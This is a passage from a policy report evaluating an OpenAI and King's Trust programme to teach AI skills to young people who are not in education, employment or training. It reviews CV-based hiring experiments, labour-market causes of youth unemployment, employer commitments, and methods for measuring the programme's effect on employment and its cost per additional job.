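| Offices | Writing, record-keeping and spreadsheets | Much of the job |

Employers' main complaints to Milburn were that young recruits lacked confidence and experience of work, and that some struggled to speak to customers or answer the phone. Only 3% of employers who recruited 16-year-olds to a first job considered poor literacy or numeracy the main problem. An AI course could help someone practise for an interview, but it can't replace a few months of serving customers.

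Demand for AI skills may spread to more practical jobs. In November 2026 the government gave four projects in Barnsley a total of more than £800,000 to teach AI skills to people including care workers and builders, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI skills* (2026). But the government is funding this training, so it is weak evidence that a care home would choose an applicant for their AI skills.

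The first claim is therefore plausible for office jobs and unproven for most of the others that NEET young people usually get.

### Experiments with job applications

To find out whether AI skills help people get interviews, researchers can show employers applications that are nearly identical except that some mention AI skills. This avoids a problem with ordinary comparisons, in which people with AI skills may also be better educated or more motivated.

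Stephany and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in August and September 2025. They recruited 1,725 people with experience of hiring, including 921 in the UK and 729 in the US. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of fictional CVs and chose one candidate from each pair to interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points overall.

The effect of AI skills depended on the job. Two equal candidates would each have a 50% chance of being chosen. AI skills raised this to between 60% and 72% for software engineers, and to between 55% and 60% for office assistants. Graphic designers gained almost nothing from only listing AI skills, although certificates helped them somewhat. Of the people judging designers, 44% expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 25% of those judging office assistants.

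The experiment has two weaknesses. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded it, although the researchers published their method in detail. More seriously, the participants were not really hiring anyone and had to pick one candidate from every pair. A real shop might interview five people out of 100, and AI skills would make no difference if it chose the five with the most retail experience.

Two other studies used real vacancies. In *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (2024), Nick Drydakis tested whether a university module on AI in business helped economics students in England. He sent the CVs of two men and two women to over 1,300 private firms, according to IZA's *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). Applications that mentioned the module led to more interviews, and to interviews for better-paid jobs. The advantage was clearest at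 large firms, which are more likely to use AI.

The other study, *Do AI skills improve employment chances?* (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2025), was less encouraging. The researchers sent CVs to 1,185 employers for entry-level jobs in the UK, randomly adding AI skills to some of them. They found no clear effect overall, although AI skills seemed to help in marketing and engineering. They applied in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so employers may value such skills more now.

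Together, the experiments suggest that AI skills probably help applicants for office jobs today. The size of the benefit in real hiring is uncertain, and 8 to 15 percentage points is likely too high for most vacancies.

### Applicants with few qualifications

In the 2025 experiment, the fictional candidates closest to the partnership's priority group were the less-educated office assistants. They had finished secondary school and taken a vocational certificate in office administration, and they were competing with graduates.

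The table shows what the researchers' estimates imply for such a candidate, assuming a 40% chance of an interview without AI skills.

| AI skills on the CV | Chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Listed by the candidate, without a certificate | 63% |
| LinkedIn certificate | 55% |
| Technology company's certificate | 56% |
| University certificate | 65% |

Stephany and colleagues emphasise the university certificate as a partial substitute for a degree, but its two-point advantage over listing the skills without a certificate is well within the margin of error. Certificates from LinkedIn and technology companies did no better than listing the skills alone, which is a reason to doubt that one from OpenAI would add much. The researchers did not test an award from a charity.

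Even these candidates had three to five years of office experience, and their CVs described using AI in those jobs. Most NEET young people have never had a job. None of the three experiments included a 19-year-old with poor GCSEs and no work history applying to a supermarket. AI skills might help that person more, because their CV has little else on it, or might not help at all, because the manager wants someone who has used a till.

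A pilot in south-west England involved people closer to this group. FutureDotNow, which promotes digital skills at work, and its partners taught digital and AI skills to people on the Restart Scheme, a government programme for the long-term unemployed. The training combined tutor-led workshops, individual coaching and supported practice. It almost doubled participants' chances of getting a job, according to FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI*. However, this result comes from the organisations that ran the pilot, and they describe it as a rapid proof of concept. If the more motivated jobseekers chose to take part, they may have been more likely to find work anyway. The coaching could also have helped more than the AI training.

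Using AI to write applications seems to help only slightly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that when a freelance-work platform gave people a tool that wrote their bids for jobs, the share of bids that got a reply rose by 0.38 percentage points, from about 7.4%. That is roughly one extra reply for every 260 bids. The estimated gain was larger for bids written with the tool, at 3.2 points, but the researchers considered this evidence only suggestive.

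As more people use AI in this way, employers can learn less from a well-written application about the person who sent it. Applicants also face more competition. Simon Wolfson, chief executive of the clothing retailer Next, said in May that applications for each shop vacancy had almost doubled within two years, according to HRreview's *UK risks 'lost generation' as youth unemployment crisis deepens*. A lesson on adapting a CV won't make anyone stand out for long, but it is still worthwhile because an applicant with a poor CV will struggle against hundreds of polished ones.

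### Whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring

AI training will help young people less if companies are using AI to replace entry-level workers. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as data entry, routine customer service and clerical work, are traditional first jobs for young people.

In his interim report, Milburn cited early evidence that vacancies are falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, and American evidence that young workers are doing worse in more exposed industries. He concluded that it was too early to call AI a major cause of the UK's NEET problem, but that it would be equally wrong to ignore it. The technology trade body techUK said he was right not to make bold assumptions.

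Youth unemployment rose from 9.2% in mid-2022 to 15.8% by the time of the interim report. It is difficult to tell how much of this rise is due to AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the Bank of England was also raising interest rates quickly that year, and employers later faced higher taxes and minimum wages.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Vacancies are falling faster in exposed occupations | Shops and hospitality, which are less exposed, are also losing jobs |
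| Labour costs | The minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds has risen by 76% since 2019–20, compared with 55% for people aged 25 and over | The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that rises since 2024 were unlikely to have cut youth employment significantly |
| Weak growth and high interest rates | Vacancies are falling across the economy | Youth unemployment has risen by more than the fall in vacancies would suggest |
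| Long-term changes in the economy | Online sales rose from under 5% of retail in 2008 to over 26% in 2024 | The change is too gradual to explain a sharp rise since 2022 |

Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing jobs. If AI were the main cause, the damage should be worst for young people in offices and call centres. If labour costs were the main cause, it should be worst in shops and restaurants, where many young workers earn close to the minimum wage. The comparison isn't perfect, because technology and finance companies use a lot of AI and are also sensitive to interest rates.

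The damage in the second group is clear in Britain. Hospitality and retail jobs fell by 140,000 in a year, according to Vigar (2026) in *Labour Market Briefing*. AI probably explains little of that fall, since it can't clear tables or stack shelves. Vacancies had their sharpest quarterly fall at businesses with fewer than ten staff, and some firms blamed labour and other operating costs, according to the University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis*.

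The evidence on labour costs is also mixed. Milburn cited an estimate by the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, that the annual cost of hiring a young person had risen by about £4,000. However, employers do not pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, on most wages for staff under 21. When 23- and 24-year-olds moved to the full adult minimum wage in 2021, their hours in low-paid sectors fell by about 5%.

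AI is therefore probably a minor cause of the current number of NEET young people, though it may already matter more for those who want office work. Its effect could grow quickly. Most of this evidence describes employers using older models, and AI agents can now do many clerical tasks from start to finish.

Graduate hiring has fallen by 8% in a year, which could also affect young people who never apply for an office job. Graduates who can't find professional work apply for jobs in shops and cafés instead, where they compete with school leavers who have no experience.

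### Why training changes who gets a job more than how many there are

Suppose a town has 100 entry-level vacancies and 300 applicants, 30 of whom have taken an AI course. Without the course, 10 of the 30 would find work. If the course raises their chance of a job from a third to a half, 15 will find work. The other 270 applicants will then fill 85 vacancies instead of 90, because the town still has only 100 jobs.

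The course can still be worthwhile. If the five extra jobs go to people who have been NEET for years and would probably have remained so, and the five who miss out soon find other jobs, the town is better off. It gains very little if the jobs go to confident graduates. This is another reason to give the partnership's places to people who are less likely to find work on their own.

Training can sometimes increase the total number of people in work. There are about 1.5 vacancies for every unemployed young person who is not in education, so some employers have jobs they can't fill. A small business might also create a post if it met someone who could use AI to handle its invoices and customer emails. But a short course for beginners is unlikely to produce many such cases.

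The National Foundation for Educational Research, an independent research organisation, made a similar criticism of youth policy in general. In *The career ladder is missing its first rung*, it warned that better support risks helping young people compete for existing openings without addressing the fall in the number of openings. Milburn shared this concern and wanted the government to make hiring young people less risky.

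In June 2026 the government announced the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, a £20m partnership with employers and trade unions (*Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*). The alliance will study how AI is changing entry-level work and advise businesses on how to redesign jobs without closing them to beginners. It is starting with digital and technology companies and should later cover eight sectors, including finance and advanced manufacturing. Retail, hospitality and social care are not among the eight, so the alliance may do little for the employers that hire most young people.

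### Getting from a course to a job

For someone who has never had a job, work experience is probably the most useful addition to a course. It provides a reference and something to talk about at interviews, and it lets an employer see how the person works.

Barnsley's AI Career Launchpad will combine six months of training with paid placements at local businesses. The government will fund the placements, and the first learners will start in early 2027, according to *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*. The scheme is worth more than £400,000 and is open to people of all ages. However, the training is linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, one level above A-levels, so it will be too difficult for many NEET young people.

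Arranging placements is expensive even when they are unpaid. If a coordinator cost £40,000 a year and arranged 200 placements, each would cost £200 to arrange. At that rate, OpenAI's £1m would pay for arranging 5,000 placements, with nothing left for teaching.

The strongest commitment employers can make is a job for everyone who finishes the training. The government's pilot AI bootcamps in Lancashire and Greater Manchester come close to this by guaranteeing a paid Level 3 apprenticeship to those who complete the course, which teaches workplace skills and basic AI. JD Sports, BAE Systems and several councils are among the employers backing the pilot. If the pilot works, the government plans to use what it learns to offer bootcamps across England in the 2027/28 academic year.

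A guaranteed apprenticeship could make a big difference because the usual system rarely reaches this group. Only 4% of apprentices were previously NEET, according to Milburn's interim report. But a guarantee also limits a programme to the number of jobs employers offer, and it would be very hard to find 25,000.

General expressions of support are worth much less. In a survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, half of employers said they would offer more apprenticeships if the government guaranteed one to every young person. Some surely would, but answering a survey doesn't commit them to anything. The Trust should ask employers how many places they will offer and by what date.

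Employers may be more willing to promise an interview than a job. An in-person interview lets an anxious applicant avoid the online screening that is now common even for warehouse and shop jobs. It also lets the employer ask about experience that rarely appears on a form, such as years spent caring for a relative.

**Wage subsidies** make it cheaper for an employer to hire someone with no experience. In a pilot starting in early 2027, Accenture, Microsoft and the software company Sage will provide at least six months of work and AI training to NEET people aged 18 to 24 in north-east England. The pilot is part of the government's Jobs Guarantee, which aims to provide 55,000 jobs for long-term unemployed young people.

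OpenAI's donation could not fund similar jobs on a large scale. Six months of work at 25 hours a week and £11 an hour costs £7,150 in wages, so £1m would pay for about 140 people. The Trust would do better to help suitable participants get jobs that the government already subsidises.

The main risks with subsidies are that employers use them for people they would have hired anyway, or let workers go when the money stops. Agreeing in advance to interview each worker for a permanent job would reduce the second risk.

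**Support in the first months.** A new worker can lose a job over problems that have little to do with skill, such as a panic attack before a shift or a shift that ends after the last bus. One large employer told Milburn it had hired a full-time social worker to support its younger staff. Small businesses can't do that, so a charity's help could be especially useful to them. At £35 an hour, half an hour a week with a mentor for 12 weeks would cost £210 per person.

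The Catch22 programme with Microsoft includes some personal support, but mostly before people find work. Its four-week course was for people who faced barriers to employment and wanted to work in technology. Career coaches helped them complete a Microsoft certificate in generative AI. Catch22 also planned to train staff at jobcentres, schools and charities to teach AI skills, and aimed to reach 15,000 people in total. It announced the programme when Microsoft was trying to train a million people in the UK by 2025, and named the Trust as another Microsoft partner.

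The announcement gave no figure for how many of Catch22's learners found jobs. It did give figures for Microsoft's earlier five-year digital skills campaign, in which more than 1.1 million people took part and more than 30,000, or about one in 37, went on to build careers in technology. Many of the others may have wanted something else from the training, or already had a job, but the gap shows that the number of people trained is a poor guide to the number who find work.

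### What the partnership has promised

The partners have so far announced only one of these five links, and only in general terms.

| Link | Example elsewhere | What the partners have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | Paid placements in Barnsley | "Work-related experience", with no stated length or pay |
| Commitments from employers | Guaranteed apprenticeships after the AI bootcamps | No named employers or number of jobs |
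| Interviews | An interview for a permanent post after a subsidised job | None |
| Wage subsidies | Six months of work in north-east England | None |
| Support in the first months | A large employer's social worker | Nothing specific to the partnership |

As Lake reported, the Trust is consulting employers about which skills to teach, but an employer can give useful advice on a syllabus without hiring anyone who completes it. The phrase "work-related experience" is vague. It could mean a month in an office, a morning's visit to one, or an exercise in answering emails from an imaginary customer. All three might be useful, but only the month in an office would give someone a reference.

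The Trust could build on the employability support it already gives. Its staff could refer participants to Jobs Guarantee places and apprenticeships. They could also use the consultation to ask each employer for something specific, such as ten interviews a year.

Interviews would be the best place to start because they are cheap and employers can agree to them quickly. If 200 employers each interviewed ten participants, the Trust could offer 2,000 interviews. It should reserve most of them for people who have never had a job, and arrange them for the week after the course ends, while participants can still explain what they learned.

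## Measuring whether the programme works

The partners could support 25,000 young people while teaching most of them very little and helping nobody into work. So the Trust also needs to track what happens to people after they sign up.

### From sign-ups to additional jobs

The table extends the earlier drop-out example to certificates and jobs, again using assumed percentages.

| What the Trust counts | People | Assumption |
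|---|---|---|
| Reached: signed up | 25,000 | The announced maximum |
| Enrolled: replied and proved eligible | 20,250 | 81% of those reached |
| Trained: completed the course | 9,810 | 48% of those enrolled |
| Certified: passed an assessment | About 4,900 | Half of those trained |
| In work after three months | About 2,450 | 25% of those trained |
| In work after six months | About 2,940 | 30% of those trained |
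| In work after twelve months | About 3,430 | 35% of those trained |
| Additional jobs after twelve months | About 100 | One percentage point of those trained |

In this example, the partners reach 25,000 only on the first count. About 3,330 of the 3,430 people in work would have found work without the programme, so only about 100 are in work because of it.

The Trust also has to define what counts as a job. A single warehouse shift before Christmas is paid work, but few people would call it a success. A reasonable rule would be at least 16 hours of paid work a week on the date of the check. The Trust should report jobs with fewer hours and college places separately.

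Reach is the loosest measure. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026), an article on the website Newsroom America, reports more than 4 million people "engaging" with content from OpenAI's free training scheme. The article's summary instead gives 4 million "engagements", which could mean far fewer people, because someone who opens ten guides may be counted ten times.

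### Surveys of participants

A survey at the end of a course is cheap and can expose a dull lesson or a bad tutor. OpenAI surveyed people who attended its AI Skills Jam for K–12 Educators, a set of workshops in eight American cities for more than 1,600 school staff. According to OpenAI, 92% of the 802 respondents left with tools they could reuse.

About 738 people said they left with useful tools. That is a good result, but only about half of those who attended responded. The true share could be anywhere from 46%, if none of the people who didn't respond left with useful tools, to 96%, if all of them did.

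Even if every teacher responded, the more important questions would remain open. A teacher might leave with a useful prompt for planning lessons and never use it again, so OpenAI would need to follow up some months later. To learn whether the workshops saved time or improved lessons, it would also need to study similar teachers who did not attend. And because teachers already have jobs, their answers are a poor guide to how a course would affect unemployed 19-year-olds.

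The Trust's main measure of success also relies on a sample. In 2025/26, 70% of 1,624 young people who had completed its UK employment and enterprise programmes achieved what the Trust calls a "positive outcome". Only 38% had found a job or become self-employed, while 27% had entered education, training or an apprenticeship and 10% were volunteering. Some people were in more than one group. The Trust's report gives no follow-up date for these UK figures, though its international arm checks after three months.

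In its accounts for the previous year, the Trust reported a rate of 71% among people who responded to its survey. On its events website, it quotes a five-year figure of three in four without mentioning survey respondents. Ethical Marketing News' *50 Life Changing Years* applies "three in four" to all 67,000 people the Trust helped in a year, although nearly three-quarters of them were on its education programmes, mostly in schools.

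People with good news may be more willing to answer a follow-up survey. Suppose 1,000 people finish the AI course and 400 respond. If 70% of those 400 are in work or education, but only 40% of the other 600 are, the survey will show 70% when the true rate is 52%. The Trust should publish the response rate beside every result and make a special effort to trace a random sample of those who don't reply.

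### Why a comparison group is needed

Many young people find work without help. Participants also tend to join programmes when things are going badly, perhaps just after losing a job, so some would be better off a few months later anyway. Simply comparing participants before and after the course would count all of this improvement as the Trust's effect.

Changes in the economy can make a programme look more or less effective than it is. The UK's NEET rate rose from 10.8% in 2022 to 12.8% at the end of 2025, mainly because youth employment fell, according to Institute for Fiscal Studies research that the Trust supported. The Trust's rate of positive outcomes also fell, from 78% in 2023/24 (The King's Trust Group, *Group Impact Report 2024*, 2024) to 71% and then 70%. Its courses may have become less effective, but the weaker job market could explain the fall just as well.

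A comparison group faces the same economy as the participants. If, after a year, 35% of participants and 34% of similar people outside the programme are in work, the best estimate of the programme's effect on employment is one percentage point.

Charities sometimes claim success without such a comparison. In November 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published figures on people helped by the employment charity Generation: You Employed, UK. DWP's *Employment Data Lab Analysis* (2024) warned that its main results could not show whether the charity's programmes had caused anyone to find work. Generation nevertheless wrote in the headline of its article, *From Data to Impact*, that the analysis showed how it "transforms employment outcomes".

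### Random assignment

The most reliable way to form a comparison group is to choose it by chance. The Trust would take applications from more eligible people than it had places for, and a computer would pick at random who got a place. With enough people, the two groups should be similar on average, even in ways nobody can measure, such as motivation.

Suppose 30% of the comparison group will be in work after six months and the Trust wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, known as the 5% significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, known as 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then:

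n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% the Trust chose, and the 0.05 at the end is the five-point rise. Because the formula squares that rise, a small effect requires a much larger trial.

| Rise in employment | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| From 30% to 35% | About 1,370 |
| From 30% to 32% | About 8,400 |
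| From 30% to 31% | About 33,300 |

A trial of 2,740 people is feasible in a programme this large. But a five-point rise would be remarkable for seven hours of teaching, and no trial within the partnership could reliably detect a rise of one point. A finding of no significant effect would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

No-shows increase the number of people the trial needs. If only 60% of the people offered a place attend, a five-point effect on those who attend becomes a three-point difference between the groups, and the trial needs about 3,760 people in each. The evaluators can't drop the no-shows from the analysis, because the people who attend are probably more motivated than the average person in the comparison group.

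The main expense is following people up. Interviewing 2,740 people once, at an assumed £30 each, would cost about £82,000, or 8% of OpenAI's donation. Some of the comparison group may take a free AI course elsewhere, in which case the trial would measure what the Trust's course adds to the training already available.

Staff may dislike turning away someone who needs help, but random selection is easy to defend when a course has too many applicants, since some will miss out anyway. It makes no sense if the Trust is struggling to fill its places. In that case, the Trust could randomly give some participants the short course and others the same course with a mentor and a guaranteed interview. That would show whether the extra help is worth paying for, but not whether the short course itself works.

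With a waiting list, the Trust could measure the programme's effect without refusing anyone. It could randomly choose half the applicants to start now and half to start in six months, then compare the groups just before the second one begins. However, this can't measure effects after a year, because by then everyone has taken the course. Some people on the list may also put off looking for work until their course starts, which would make the programme seem more effective than it is.

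Testing whether the course improves AI skills would be much easier than testing whether it helps people find work. Suppose 40% of people without training can find most of the false claims in an AI-written CV, and the course raises this to 60%. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and the Trust could have the result within weeks. This is the best first trial for the partnership, because the course can't help people find work through better AI skills if it doesn't improve those skills.

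### Matching through government records

Matching is cheaper and doesn't require refusing anyone a place. Evaluators search existing records for people who resemble the participants but did not take part. DWP offers this through its Employment Data Lab, a service for organisations that help people into work. According to DWP's methodology report, the organisation sends details of its participants, and DWP's analysts link them to government records and estimate the programme's effect where they can.

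The analysts can follow people for years without sending questionnaires. They tracked participants in Durham County Council's youth programme for two to four years and chose their three main measures before starting the analysis. Choosing the measures first matters because testing 20 measures at the 5% level will produce about one apparent effect by chance.

The Trust's costs would be mostly staff time. It would need to record participants' identifying details and start dates accurately, and tell them how it would use the information. The Justice Data Lab, a similar service for programmes that try to reduce reoffending, does not charge for its analysis, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Justice Data Lab statistics compliance review* (2025).

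Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. Two 20-year-olds may have the same exam results and benefit history, but only one of them wants to learn about AI. If the keener one takes the course and would have found work sooner anyway, matching will overstate the effect. It can also understate the effect if staff give places to people with problems that the records don't show.

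Getting data for the whole UK is another problem. DWP left Scottish participants out of its main analysis of the charity Street League because it lacked the data. Northern Ireland has a separate benefits system, which could make its participants hard to include too. Scotland and Northern Ireland accounted for a third of the young people the Trust supported in 2024/25.

Records also arrive late. In its interim report on a Nottingham programme, DWP could not estimate effects on education because its data stopped at the end of the 2021/22 academic year.

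The Trust could use both methods, with a trial in a few busy centres and matching for everyone else. If matching also produced results similar to the trial's in those busy centres, the matched results elsewhere would be more believable.

### Evaluations of the Trust's own programmes

Outside researchers have tested parts of the Trust's work without finding clear effects on employment or reoffending. The largest study, which the government commissioned in 1999, examined the Trust's support for young people starting businesses. In *Long-term Evaluation of Self-employment Assistance Provided by the Prince's Trust*, Meager, Bates and Cowling (2001) described four surveys of a sample of 2,000 people in England aged 18 to 30.

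*An Evaluation of Business Start-Up Support for Young People* (2003) compared participants in a start-up programme with a matched group. People who had left the programme were no more likely to be in work than the comparison group, and those in work earned no more. The study shows that a programme can be popular and well run without making people more employable, but it is weak evidence about an AI course because it is over 20 years old and concerns running a business.

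A smaller study looked at a Trust scheme in which former prisoners mentored young adults before and after their release from prison. The Trust sent the Justice Data Lab records of 98 people, but the analysts could use only 35. Of these, 54% reoffended within a year, compared with 60% of a matched group, according to the lab's *Re-offending Analysis* (2013).

A 6-point fall in reoffending would be valuable, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from a 24-point fall to a 12-point rise. The analysts told readers they could not claim that the mentoring had reduced reoffending "by 6 percentage points or by any other amount". They also stressed that the result did not show that the mentoring had failed.

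An evaluation of a related charity, the Prince's Scottish Youth Business Trust, surveyed 344 people who had received support but a comparison group of only 50 who had registered and received no award, according to Scottish Enterprise. With 50 people, the margin of error on a percentage can be as large as 14 points either way.

### Results from other youth programmes

Some youth programmes seem to get more people into work. Springboard, which helps people aged 16 to 29 in Hull and the Humber, raised the share of participants in work by 2 to 7 percentage points, according to DWP's *Employment Data Lab Analysis*, which followed them for two years. If the partnership achieved a 2-point rise at £40 a person, it would be a clear success.

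The results were less clear for Hertfordshire's Pathways to Success, a programme for NEET people aged 16 to 25. One of its main results was not statistically significant. After a year, though, the programme had cut the share of participants in DWP's leftover category, "other", by 7 to 14 percentage points. That could be progress for people who had lost touch with services, but leaving this category does not necessarily mean getting a job.

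Randomised trials in the United States provide stronger evidence, but they tested much more intensive help. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Peter Schochet, John Burghardt and Sheena McConnell, 2008) studied about 15,400 disadvantaged 16- to 24-year-olds who had applied to Job Corps, a national programme of education and job training. Participants stayed for about eight months on average, and most lived at a training centre. By the fourth year, they were earning about 12% more than they otherwise would have. Nine years of tax records showed that the gain then faded, except among those who had applied at ages 20 to 24.

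Less intensive training did worse. Howard Bloom and colleagues (1997) reported on a trial of about 20,000 applicants for services under the Job Training Partnership Act. Adults' earnings rose modestly over 30 months, but the researchers found no significant gain for young people who had left school.

Year Up has one of the best records. It gives people aged 18 to 24 about six months of training, then a six-month internship. In *Benefits that Last* (2022), David Fein and Samuel Dastrup found that it was still raising earnings substantially seven years after people joined a trial of about 2,500 applicants. Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, several hundred times OpenAI's £40, and selected applicants who seemed likely to finish.

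These trials are a reason to expect little from training alone and more from training with a substantial work placement, though they can't show how a short AI course would perform in Britain. They also show why a check after three months is not enough. At that point, people on a long course may still be behind those who went straight into work, and a gain that appears later may not last.

Good British evidence is scarcer. The Youth Futures Foundation, which studies how to get young people into work, says that apprenticeships are linked to higher pay and employment but that there is limited robust evidence that they cause these gains. It is planning a study with King's College London using linked government records on education, jobs, benefits and earnings. Given this uncertainty about apprenticeships, the Trust has little basis for assuming that a much shorter course helps.

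### The cost of an additional job

Suppose 25,000 people take part and OpenAI's £1m is the only cost. If the programme raises the share of participants in work by one percentage point, 250 more people will have jobs, at a cost of £4,000 each. If it raises the share by a tenth of a point, 25 more people will have jobs, at £40,000 each.

A cost of £4,000 would be good value if the jobs lasted, since someone working 25 hours a week at £11 an hour earns £14,300 a year. At £40,000, the programme would be poor value as a way to create employment, though participants might still have learned something useful. The difference between the two results is too small for any feasible trial to detect, so the Trust should publish a range for the cost rather than a single figure.

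Without a comparison group, the Trust could greatly understate the cost of each additional job. If 30% of the 25,000 young people would have found work anyway and the programme raised that to 31%, 7,750 would be in work, but only 250 of them because of the programme. Dividing £1m by all 7,750 gives £129 per job. The cost per additional job would be £4,000.

Estimates of "social value" have the same problem on a larger scale. They put a monetary value on outcomes such as higher earnings, lower welfare spending and better wellbeing. NEF Consulting's *Prince's Trust* put the charity's value to society at £1.4bn over ten years, using an assumption about how many people would have stopped claiming benefits anyway. If evaluators assume that half would have done so, but the true share is 80%, their estimate of that part of the value will be two and a half times the true figure.

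The Trust's 2026 anniversary report estimated that the Trust had created at least £11.4bn of value over 50 years and could create £105m for every 10,000 more people it supports. This rate is an average over programmes that mostly cost far more than £40 per person, so it is not a sound basis for valuing the partnership, which it would put at over £260m.

In March 2025 the Trust chose an outside evaluator, WPI Economics, from seven bidders to study its social return, according to Find Tender's *King's Trust Social Return on Investment Evaluation*. For the partnership, it would do better to pay for a comparison group first and estimate the monetary value of the benefits afterwards.

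### What the partners should publish, and when

The last participants won't reach the twelve-month check until about May 2029, a year after the partnership ends. The partners should commit now to a timetable for publishing the results, because a disappointing result is easier to delay without one.

| When | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Before the first course | What "supported" means; the budget; the main measures; how evaluators will form the comparison group |
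| Every six months from May 2027 | People reached, enrolled, trained and certified, with the number of NEET people in each; hours of teaching; money spent; OpenAI's staff time |
| By the end of 2027 | Results of the trial of AI skills |
| By February 2029 | Share of all trained participants in work after three and six months, with response rates |
| By August 2029 | Share in work after twelve months, with moves into education shown separately |
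| As soon as government records allow, perhaps in 2030 | Additional jobs, the margin of error and the cost of each |

Early participants can provide useful results much sooner. Someone who finishes in June 2027 will reach the six-month check in December, when the Trust will still have about five months to change the course.
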